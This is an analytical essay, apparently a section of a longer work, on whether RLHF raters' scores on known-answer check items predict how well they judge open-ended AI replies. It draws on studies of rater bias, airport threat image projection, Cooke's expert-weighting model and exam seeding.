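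Ruth's score on a morning test is accurate, but only for the morning. Spreading the tests across her shift would solve the problem if tiredness affected her work on timetables and her medical ratings equally. But tiredness may change which answers she likes without affecting what she notices, so the timetable tests could miss a change in her medical ratings.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a specific form of this, in which raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance. At six in the evening, Ruth might still add 35 minutes to 9:40 correctly, yet prefer the reply that tells an anxious patient everything will be fine over the one that suggests a blood test.

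The hypothesis is untested, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that a rater's preference for reassurance should grow with their total exposure to such content, but only the companies have the records needed to test it. A company could plot each rater's known-answer accuracy and preference for reassuring replies against hours of exposure. If the preference rises while accuracy stays flat, the known-answer items do not detect the change. The company would also have to check that the mix of prompts had stayed the same, since reassurance may suit some prompts better.

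### Errors that a checkable task can miss

Open-ended comparisons contain many details that a rater can get right or wrong. A letter of condolence may name the wrong relative, and a travel plan may send someone to a museum on a day it is closed. A rater who skims will miss both mistakes. Yeh and colleagues' check of Anthropic's dataset supports this, since they judged that most of the labels rejected by both the AI models and the new raters were plain mistakes.

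Marcus reads carefully and makes a different kind of error. He would spot the closed museum, but when both travel plans are sound, he prefers the one that compliments the user's taste.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, show that style can still influence raters who are paying attention. They gave raters some pairs in which one reply answered a completely different request. The raters scored that reply lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. Even so, their overall scores gave little weight to factual errors compared with problems such as a refusal to answer.

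In a second experiment with a similar design, hidden instructions made the AI models sound either authoritative or unsure. The researchers checked a sample of the replies for errors themselves and compared their findings with the raters'. Raters missed more factual errors when the reply sounded authoritative and fewer when it sounded unsure. Assertiveness also correlated with perceived quality at 0.68, though better replies may come across as more assertive. The researchers' own checks served as the standard, and the models were from 2023, so the size of the effect may be different now.

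A reply to the wrong request is a very easy test. A better objection to the second premise is that even a much harder test might not catch Marcus, as the Bradley-Terry formula can show. Suppose that a careful rater sees a planted timetable error as worth 4 units of reward, and that one piece of advice is better than another by only 0.5. Marcus unknowingly adds 1 unit to any reply that flatters the user. In both comparisons in this invented example, the worse reply is the flattering one:

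| Comparison | Real difference | Unbiased rater picks the better reply | Marcus picks the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two timetables | 4 | 98% | 95% |
| Two pieces of advice | 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

On 40 timetables, Marcus would make about two mistakes and an unbiased rater about one, a difference too small to notice. When he judges the advice, the same bias reverses his usual choice. A clear error outweighs a stylistic preference, but when two sound replies are similar in quality, there may be nothing to outweigh the preference.

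The auditor can partly address this by making the planted errors subtler and putting the flattery in the flawed reply. If the error were worth only 1 unit, Marcus's score would fall to 50%, while an unbiased rater would score 73%. But the auditor has to know which features to test. A set of items that tests only for flattery and length won't detect a rater who is swayed by bullet points.

### The same person on two kinds of question

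The best case for the third premise is that raters have no reason to treat known-answer items differently if they can't tell which items are tests and the pay and time limits are the same throughout. Careful reading is also partly a habit, and habits tend to carry over from one task to the next.

However, a rater can change methods without suspecting a test, because different questions call for different methods. Tomas checks a timetable against each condition and stops when he finds a conflict. With two poems, he has no conditions to check, so he goes by whatever strikes him that day. He puts the same effort into both tasks, but it leads him to an answer only on the timetable.

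*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar for questions about who should receive a donated kidney. In the larger of its two studies, 52 people answered up to 60 questions in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions were repeated, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. Every session also contained attention checks, in which one patient would lose years of life by receiving the kidney. The researchers discarded any session in which the participant failed a check.

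On three repeated questions where nearly everybody agreed, people gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial questions, they did so 86–88% of the time, although some individuals were close to 50%, the lowest possible score. A person's near-perfect consistency on the uncontroversial questions was therefore a poor guide to how consistently they would answer the controversial ones.

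People do not seem to have changed their answers out of haste. On the controversial questions, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice (a median of eight seconds, compared with six). Their answers were also less stable when the two patients scored nearly the same by their own priorities, as estimated from their other answers. Even so, 86–88% is fairly high, and most people had a clear leaning. The questions were also simpler than most comparisons of AI replies, with only five facts about each patient.

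Changing how a question is asked can have a larger effect. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge the same pairs of replies in two ways at different times. In one task, the students chose the better reply or said there was no difference. In the other, they rated each reply separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the two ratings to see which reply the student preferred. A student's two judgments matched only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when both chose between the replies (59%).

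Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the tasks, and the students' answers were opposite in only about 12% of cases. Still, the raters and replies were the same in both tasks, so the difference is probably due partly to the format of the question and partly to ordinary day-to-day variation. A timetable and a question about lending money differ in far more than format, so an auditor should at least ask for the same kind of answer on both.

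### What remains among the raters who pass

Ingrid's case makes the fourth premise attractive. She passes every timetable test, disagrees with most people about advice, and is not making a mistake. If everyone who passes is like her, the remaining disagreement is about values, and the company can decide how to weigh it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reasons similarly. Three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 71% of the time. They agreed more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The paper treats 71% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these labels, and attributes most of its model's remaining errors to ambiguity in the pairs themselves.

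Preferences also appear to be highly repeatable once a project has filtered its raters and averaged their answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about where to place advertisements in AI replies and kept only the data that passed its quality checks, which included a question with a verifiable answer. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves, the preferences estimated from the two halves correlated at about 0.97, so random error among the remaining raters had nearly averaged out. But if most raters were misled by the same feature of style, both halves would contain the same error and still agree.

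Tomas is the main problem for this premise because he has no view on many questions, so his disagreement with other raters is not a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that answers given without a view are common in AI feedback. They borrow two terms from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it, and a constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out.

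In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI conversations, the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences, and attributed only 9% to confusion or inattention. They classified each case by judging what could plausibly explain it, so some of the non-attitudes may have been careless clicks. They add that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. In their second dataset, PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are, traits such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

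In the PluriHarms data, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent raters judged the prompts more harmful on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out. An auditor who assumed that only small errors remained would have missed these reversals.

However, the 18.6% seems to be the sum of two results from a simulation in the paper's appendix. The simulation used panels of five raters and split the rater pool at the median level of inconsistency. Using only the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11, for a total of 28. If the 18.6% is that total, removing the inconsistent raters alone reversed the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

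The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of that rater's scores. A very careful rater who sees a big difference between mild and severe prompts on the same theme could therefore look inconsistent. The results show that verdicts depend on which raters a company keeps, but they don't show that the raters it removes have no real preferences.

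Small errors can also matter if many raters make them in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* illustrates this with assumed numbers. If 20% of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of reply, the overall preference for it rises by three points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will not remove this shift. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rise from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward, and training can then favour that kind of reply across thousands of prompts.

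Errors on close calls may do disproportionate damage. When Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's data, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in reward nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. Real raters are unlikely to do this much harm, because people without a settled view answer more or less at random rather than consistently choosing the wrong answer. But on close calls, Marcus's bias decides the outcome and Tomas has the least information to work with.

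### Why a fail is stronger evidence than a pass

These objections do much more to weaken the case for trusting raters who pass than the case for worrying about raters who fail. Someone who can't find an obvious conflict in a short timetable probably isn't reading it, and someone who doesn't read advice can't judge it either. But a rater can read carefully and still judge advice badly.

An invented pool of 1,000 raters shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 10% are careless, and that 80% of the careless raters and 5% of the careful ones fail the test. Suppose also that all the careless raters are unreliable on open-ended work, and that a quarter of the careful ones are too, for reasons like those of Marcus, Ruth and Tomas. The unreliable careful raters are no more likely to fail the test than the other careful raters.

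| | Fail | Pass | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless and unreliable | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Careful but unreliable | 11 | 214 | 225 |
| Careful and reliable | 34 | 641 | 675 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |
| Share who are unreliable | 73% | 27% | 32.5% |

Before the test, the chance that a rater is unreliable is 32.5%. Failing raises it to 73%, while passing lowers it only to 27%. A longer test would hardly help. Even if it caught every careless rater and failed nobody else, a quarter of those who passed would still be unreliable, for reasons the test doesn't measure.

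A different test could do better. Suppose the auditor adds items in which the flawed reply is flattering or confident. If 40% of the careful but unreliable raters now fail and the other failure rates stay the same, the chance that a rater who passes is unreliable drops to about 19%. The improvement comes from testing for another cause of error, not from measuring attention more precisely.

A rater who fails may still be reliable. This is true of 34 of the 125 raters who fail in the table, which is one more reason to retest people before removing them.

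The value of a pass depends mostly on how many careful raters are unreliable. If 5% of them were unreliable, rather than a quarter, a pass on the original test would roughly halve the chance that a rater is unreliable, from 14.5% to about 7%. Finding out which figure is closer to the truth requires data on how the same people perform on both kinds of work.

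## Whether scores on known-answer items predict the quality of judgments

The most direct way to measure transfer is to have the same raters answer known-answer items and make open-ended judgments, score each rater on both, and correlate the scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that both scores rank the raters identically, while 0 would mean that the known-answer score gives no indication of how good a rater's open-ended judgments are. The researcher's choice of items and raters can make the measured correlation much too low or much too high.

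### Measuring transfer

Every score is partly luck. In statistics, a score's reliability is the share of the variation between people that comes from real differences between them. Researchers often estimate it by splitting a test in half and correlating the two halves. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so they then adjust for length with the Spearman-Brown formula. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its reliability becomes

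k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the halves of a 40-item test correlate at 0.54, for example, the whole test has a reliability of 0.70.

Luck in either score weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Suppose the true correlation between skill on known-answer items and the quality of open-ended judgments is 0.6, and the scores measuring them have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, respectively. A researcher will observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.35. Dividing by √0.35 recovers 0.6, the correlation between the underlying traits. But a company has only the test score, and its correlation with the true quality of a rater's judgments is 0.6 × √0.7, or about 0.50. If both follow a bell curve, a rater in the top half on the test has about a two in three chance of being in the top half on quality.

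Screening lowers the correlation further. If the company has already dismissed everyone in the bottom half of the test, the remaining scores are closer together and predict less. With a straight-line relationship and even scatter around it, the correlation among those who remain is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation before screening and u is the spread of the remaining test scores divided by the original spread. Removing the bottom half of a bell curve gives a u of 0.60, so the 0.35 falls to 0.22. A study of people who have all passed the same test can therefore find almost no transfer even when the test removed many poor raters.

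Mixing very different groups inflates the correlation between scores on known-answer items and the quality of judgments. If a study combines 50 careful lawyers with 50 people who click at random, the correlation across all 100 can exceed 0.8 even if the scores don't predict quality among the lawyers.

The score for open-ended work is harder to define. Ideally, it would count the judgments that a rater would withdraw after careful thought, or that depend on something the rater agrees is irrelevant. Researchers usually measure agreement with other people instead, which depends on more than the rater. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, sorted 100 political texts themselves, rewrote the instructions to make them clearer, and sorted the same texts again. Agreement among the three of them rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance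 and 1 is perfect. Some of the gain may come from having seen the texts before, but their skill is unlikely to have changed that much. When instructions are vague, even good raters will get low agreement scores, and the correlation with any test will be weaker.

### Tracking brightness, then rating engagement

The study closest to this question, *Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023), comes from research on emotion rather than AI feedback. It introduces two one-minute tests for people who rate videos. In one, a program makes a green screen brighter and darker, and the rater follows the changes by turning a mouse wheel. In the other, the program varies the pitch of a tone. Both tests are generated items with known answers, because the program sets the correct curve in advance.

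The raters then used the same wheel to track how engaged the player seemed in 30 one-minute clips of shooting games. These ratings have no correct answer, so the researchers compared each person's curve with the median curve of four others who had watched the same clips. All the scores measured how often two curves moved in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 0 meant that the curves moved in the same direction half the time, and the researchers called anyone below 0 unreliable.

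Ten of the raters were staff or master's students at the University of Malta with relevant training. The other ten came from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

| | Trained raters | Crowd raters |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test, reliable on engagement | 6 | 0 |
| Failed the test, reliable on engagement | 3 | 0 |
| Passed the test, unreliable on engagement | 1 | 0 |
| Failed the test, unreliable on engagement | 0 | 10 |

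The test classified 16 of the 20 people correctly, and Barthet and colleagues conclude that it predicts reliability with 80% accuracy. But ten of the 16 are the crowd raters, who all failed both parts. Among the ten trained raters, the test was right about only six, and all three whom it failed later rated engagement reliably. Ignoring the test and trusting only the trained raters would have classified 19 of the 20 correctly. This is the problem of mixed groups, and the study provides no evidence that the test can identify the better raters within either group.

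The gap between the groups may come from differences in equipment and working conditions rather than in care or skill. The trained raters all worked in one room, with the same screen, headphones and mouse, and a researcher was there to answer questions. The crowd raters worked in their own locations with their own equipment, and a bad mouse would lower a person's scores on both tasks. Even the trained raters averaged only 0.09 on the brightness test, which means their curves moved the right way about 55% of the time. Since a brightening screen is easy to see, the score probably depends a lot on timing and on how a person handles the wheel.

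The standard for engagement also differed between the groups, because the researchers compared trained raters with other trained raters, and crowd raters with other crowd raters, all of whom had failed the test. A crowd rater who watched the games closely might have looked unreliable for disagreeing with four colleagues who hadn't.

Barthet and colleagues describe their study as a pilot and plan to test more people and tasks. Like this one, later studies should use an open-ended target and keep each rater's own answers out of the standard used to judge that rater. But 20 people are too few to measure a moderate correlation precisely. An observed correlation of 0.35 would have a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.69 with 20 raters, and from 0.22 to 0.47 with 200.

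### Ninety raters of AI replies

Liu and colleagues, whose theory of bonuses is described above, tested known-answer items on AI feedback. They recruited 90 people through Prolific and asked them to pick the safer reply in nine comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine were known-answer items, and raters who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay.

For 45 of the raters, the two items were ordinary comparisons with a very clear answer. A reward model trained on the dataset gave one reply a probability above 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added line that told them which reply to select. The researchers then checked how often each rater matched the dataset's existing labels on the other seven comparisons:

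| Known-answer items | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that realistic items are better for identifying good raters. The comparison is fair because the two versions differ only in the added line.

However, the two gaps differ by only about four points, or less than a third of one comparison per rater. A rough calculation that treats each rater's seven answers as independent puts the margin of error for this difference at ten points or more, so instructed checks could be as good as realistic items, or better. The 11-point gap for realistic items is better supported, but even under the most favourable assumptions its interval runs from about 4 to 18 points.

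The study also provides little evidence about open-ended judgments. The researchers kept only comparisons in which a reward model gave the recorded label a probability above 90%, so that matching it would be a fair sign of quality. The experiment shows that people who get two very clear safety questions right tend to get seven fairly clear ones right too. It does not cover close calls, where a rater like Marcus would go wrong.

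Shared values could also explain part of the gap. In one of the seven comparisons, a user wants to shame a political opponent over their past in a debate. Both replies help, one by suggesting quotes from the opponent and the other by suggesting a search for embarrassing information that few people know. A rater who thinks politicians' pasts are fair game may disagree with the existing labels on both this item and the known-answer items. The two scores would then rise and fall together because the rater and the original labellers disagree about harm, even if everyone read carefully.

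### Whether passing one check predicts passing another

Scores on known-answer items cannot predict the quality of open-ended work if they do not predict each other. Barthet and colleagues found a correlation between their two tests of 0.89 among the trained raters but −0.29 among the crowd raters, although the second was not statistically significant. They suggest that some crowd raters had poor speakers or were listening to music, and conclude that projects like theirs need both tests.

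Their selection method alone could have produced the negative correlation. They recruited 25 crowd raters and kept the ten with the best average across the brightness and pitch tests. A rater who did badly on one test could make the top ten only by doing well on the other, which pushes the correlation down among those selected. The negative correlation therefore does not show that attention to one test is unrelated to attention to the other.

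Short attention checks can mislead in a similar way. In a hypothetical pool, 90% of raters are attentive and pass any check 97% of the time, while 10% are careless and pass half the time. Even if no rater ever changes groups, the results of two single checks correlate at only 0.28, and only about a third of the raters who fail the first check fail the second. A researcher who put one check in each of two tasks might wrongly conclude that raters' attention varies from task to task.

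With ten checks in each task, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.80 if raters' attention stays the same across the two tasks. A much lower correlation would be evidence that raters who attend to one task neglect the other.

Some evidence suggests that performance on known-answer tests lasts. Hardmeier and Hofer studied airport security screeners, some of whom had been selected with an X-ray recognition test when they applied for the job. After at least a year of work, those screeners did significantly better on a second X-ray test than the others. But both tests had correct answers and used X-ray images, so the result is stronger evidence that the skill lasts than that it carries over to other kinds of judgment.

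### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have used a form of generated item for decades, in a system called threat image projection. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag while a screener is examining it. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the system records a hit or a miss. Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the system also reveals the answer immediately.

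Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. False threats appeared in 2.9% of bags. A screener's hit rate reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 events, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. The researchers cite 0.7 as a minimum for a first indication, and recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, where a result has consequences for the individual. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 events and 0.9 about 390.

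Easy items probably made the screeners' scores less reliable. Buser and colleagues report that Hofer and Schwaninger found reliabilities above 0.7 for checked luggage but no higher than 0.58 for cabin bags. Screeners caught nearly all the threats in cabin bags, so their scores differed little. Easy items also make it hard to distinguish between raters in an audit.

Raters may need fewer items than screeners, because screeners have all passed the same training and certification. In the invented pool used earlier, where accuracy averages 80% and varies moderately, the reliability of a test with n items is n / (n + 20). Reliability is therefore 0.67 with 40 items and 0.09 with two.

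Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how well screeners detect real threats. They used almost 1,200 covert tests, spread over 474 screeners, in which people tried to carry actual prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the projected threats were also more likely to catch the real ones.

Screeners faced an average of only 2.5 covert tests each, so an individual screener's record is mostly luck. If each covert test were as informative as one projected image, the record would have a reliability of about 0.06. Even a perfect true correlation would then appear as √(0.7 × 0.06), or about 0.2. This may help explain why an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

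The airport research suggests that an auditor may not need perfect imitations of real prompts and replies. Buser and colleagues cite another study in which screeners at an international airport judged about a third of projected images to look unrealistic. If that was also true of the images in Buser and colleagues' own study, the scores predicted real performance anyway.

Projected and real threats do require the same skill, however, because the screener looks for the same kinds of weapon in the same kinds of bag. Judgments about real bags can also be checked by opening them. Using scores on planted timetable errors to predict how well someone finds real errors in a travel plan is a similar inference. The same scores are much weaker evidence of how well someone judges a letter of condolence, because that takes a different skill and may have no correct answer.

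The system at this airport also measured only sensitivity, not specificity, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%.

### Experts weighted by seed questions

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that relies directly on transfer from questions with known answers to questions without them. When nobody knows the answer to an important question, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea, a government may ask a panel of experts. Cooke's "classical model" weights each expert by how well they answer seed questions, which are other questions from their field whose answers the analyst has or will soon have.

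For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, and should be 90% sure that the truth lies between the low and the high one. The method then scores two things:

- Statistical accuracy is the probability of a record at least as far off as the expert's if their stated probabilities were right. This is a form of calibration against the truth. If seven of ten true values fell outside someone's 90% ranges, for instance, the chance of that many misses would be about one in 110,000.
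- Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

In one seed question from a study of food-borne illness, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that the experts' medians averaged 533, but the weighted panel's median was close to 200. A panel that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights also had a median close to 200. The advantage on this question therefore came from using the ranges, and the weights contributed little.

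Weights chosen to fit the seed questions naturally do well on those questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether they also beat equal weights on other questions. He left out one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest, and tested them on the missing one. The weighted panel beat the equally weighted one in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

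*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) instead split the seed questions of 13 studies into halves and used each half to set the experts' weights for the other. The weighted panel won 20 of the 26 comparisons, and Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012. That figure treats the two halves of a study as independent, but they have the same experts. The weighted panel won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two and won one of the two in the remaining two. Counting each study once and leaving out the two with split results raises the probability to about 0.03.

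Cooke also objected that Clemen's method was biased against weighting. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain the bias with a coin example. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts fit the results equally well and deserve equal weight, so the panel's combined probability of heads is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining results favour the first expert by four to one. The panel's probability of tails falls to 0.32, and the analyst then tests it on the omitted tail. Leaving out a head causes the opposite error. The objection is sound, and it applies to any audit that tests raters' weights by removing one item at a time from a short list.

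Later studies mostly favour the weights. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged over every possible split. Weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the data. Other researchers had found a significant advantage in 28 older studies but not in a larger set of 40, though Colson and Cooke question their calculations. Cooke was involved in much of the favourable research, but the data are public.

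The weighted panels had an advantage because their ranges were narrower, which outweighed their slightly lower statistical accuracy. On the questions held back for testing, their statistical accuracy averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted panels. A user who cared only about statistical accuracy could reasonably prefer equal weights.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differed by more than luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel members 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of different people's answers. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This supports the premise that known-answer scores measure lasting traits, at least within a single set of questions. They estimate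 that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

The weights of individual experts were much less stable than the advantage of the method. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1, depending on which questions the analyst used. The same could happen to a company with a few dozen known-answer items, so weighting might improve its labels on average and still be unfair to particular raters.

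All of these tests compare seed questions with other seed questions. The questions the panels were asked seldom get an answer soon enough to check, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not extend to them. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists subjects such as volcanic hazards, invasive carp in Lake Erie and food prices after Brexit. Most of the panels' questions have an answer even if nobody knows it yet, whereas no later event will show whether the user should have received blunt or gentle advice about lending money to a brother.

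The seed questions in Cooke's method also come from the same field as the real ones and ask for the same kind of answer. Analysts work hard to achieve this, and in the ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best set of questions took longer than producing them. An auditor who weights people's medical ratings by their scores on timetable questions has not matched the questions in this way, so the success of Cooke's method is no evidence that such weights would work.

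### Exam answers with marks already on file

Marking school exam essays is closer to open-ended judgment, and exam boards monitor examiners with a kind of known-answer item. Senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. The board then slips these answers, called seeds, into the work of other examiners, who do not know which they are. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the workload, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), a report by Ofqual, England's exams regulator. Regulations from 2009 required boards to compare each examiner with a senior one at regular intervals during on-screen marking, as *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement* describes.

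Seeds avoid several problems of generated items because they are real answers from the same exam, they look like the other answers, and examiners mark them using the same scheme. It is therefore far more plausible that accuracy on seeds predicts accuracy on other answers than that accuracy on puzzles predicts how well someone judges poems.

The disadvantage is that the key is an opinion. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* points out that the system assumes a hierarchy in which the most senior examiner defines the best way to mark. A high score on the seeds shows that an examiner marks as the senior examiner would, with the same biases.

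An AI company could use the same system for advice or creative writing by having a lead rater supply the answers. The test would then measure agreement with the lead rater rather than correctness, and someone like Ingrid, who is careful but prefers blunt advice, would fail. That may be the right test if the company has decided whose judgment it wants. The company can also check directly whether agreement on the seeds predicts agreement on ordinary comparisons, by having the lead rater judge a random sample of each person's ordinary comparisons without seeing their choices and correlating the two agreement rates.

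### A study of raters who judge open-ended replies

Together, these studies suggest that a proper test for AI feedback would give about 200 unscreened raters around 100 generated items each, spread over several weeks. Lawyers, doctors and general raters would need separate analyses, to avoid the problem that undermined the study of engagement ratings.

For the second score, the researchers could show each rater some open-ended comparisons twice, making an irrelevant change the second time, such as swapping the order of the replies or adding a compliment to the user. Some of the changes should affect length, to detect raters who always pick the longer reply. The researchers could also ask raters to reconsider some of their choices after reading the best arguments on both sides. The score would be the share of choices that stay the same.

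The audit should include both clear and contested comparisons. Nakamura and colleagues show a practical way to select them. They had 13 AI models label the same texts, then gave crowd raters the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The crowd raters also disagreed more on the second group. If known-answer scores predicted the quality of judgments only on the clear comparisons, the audit would mostly be measuring attention.

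Finally, the researchers should report the correlation for all raters, which shows whether the test is worth running. They should also report it for only those who would have passed the company's usual test, which shows whether a rater who passes with 95% deserves more trust than one who passes with 80%.
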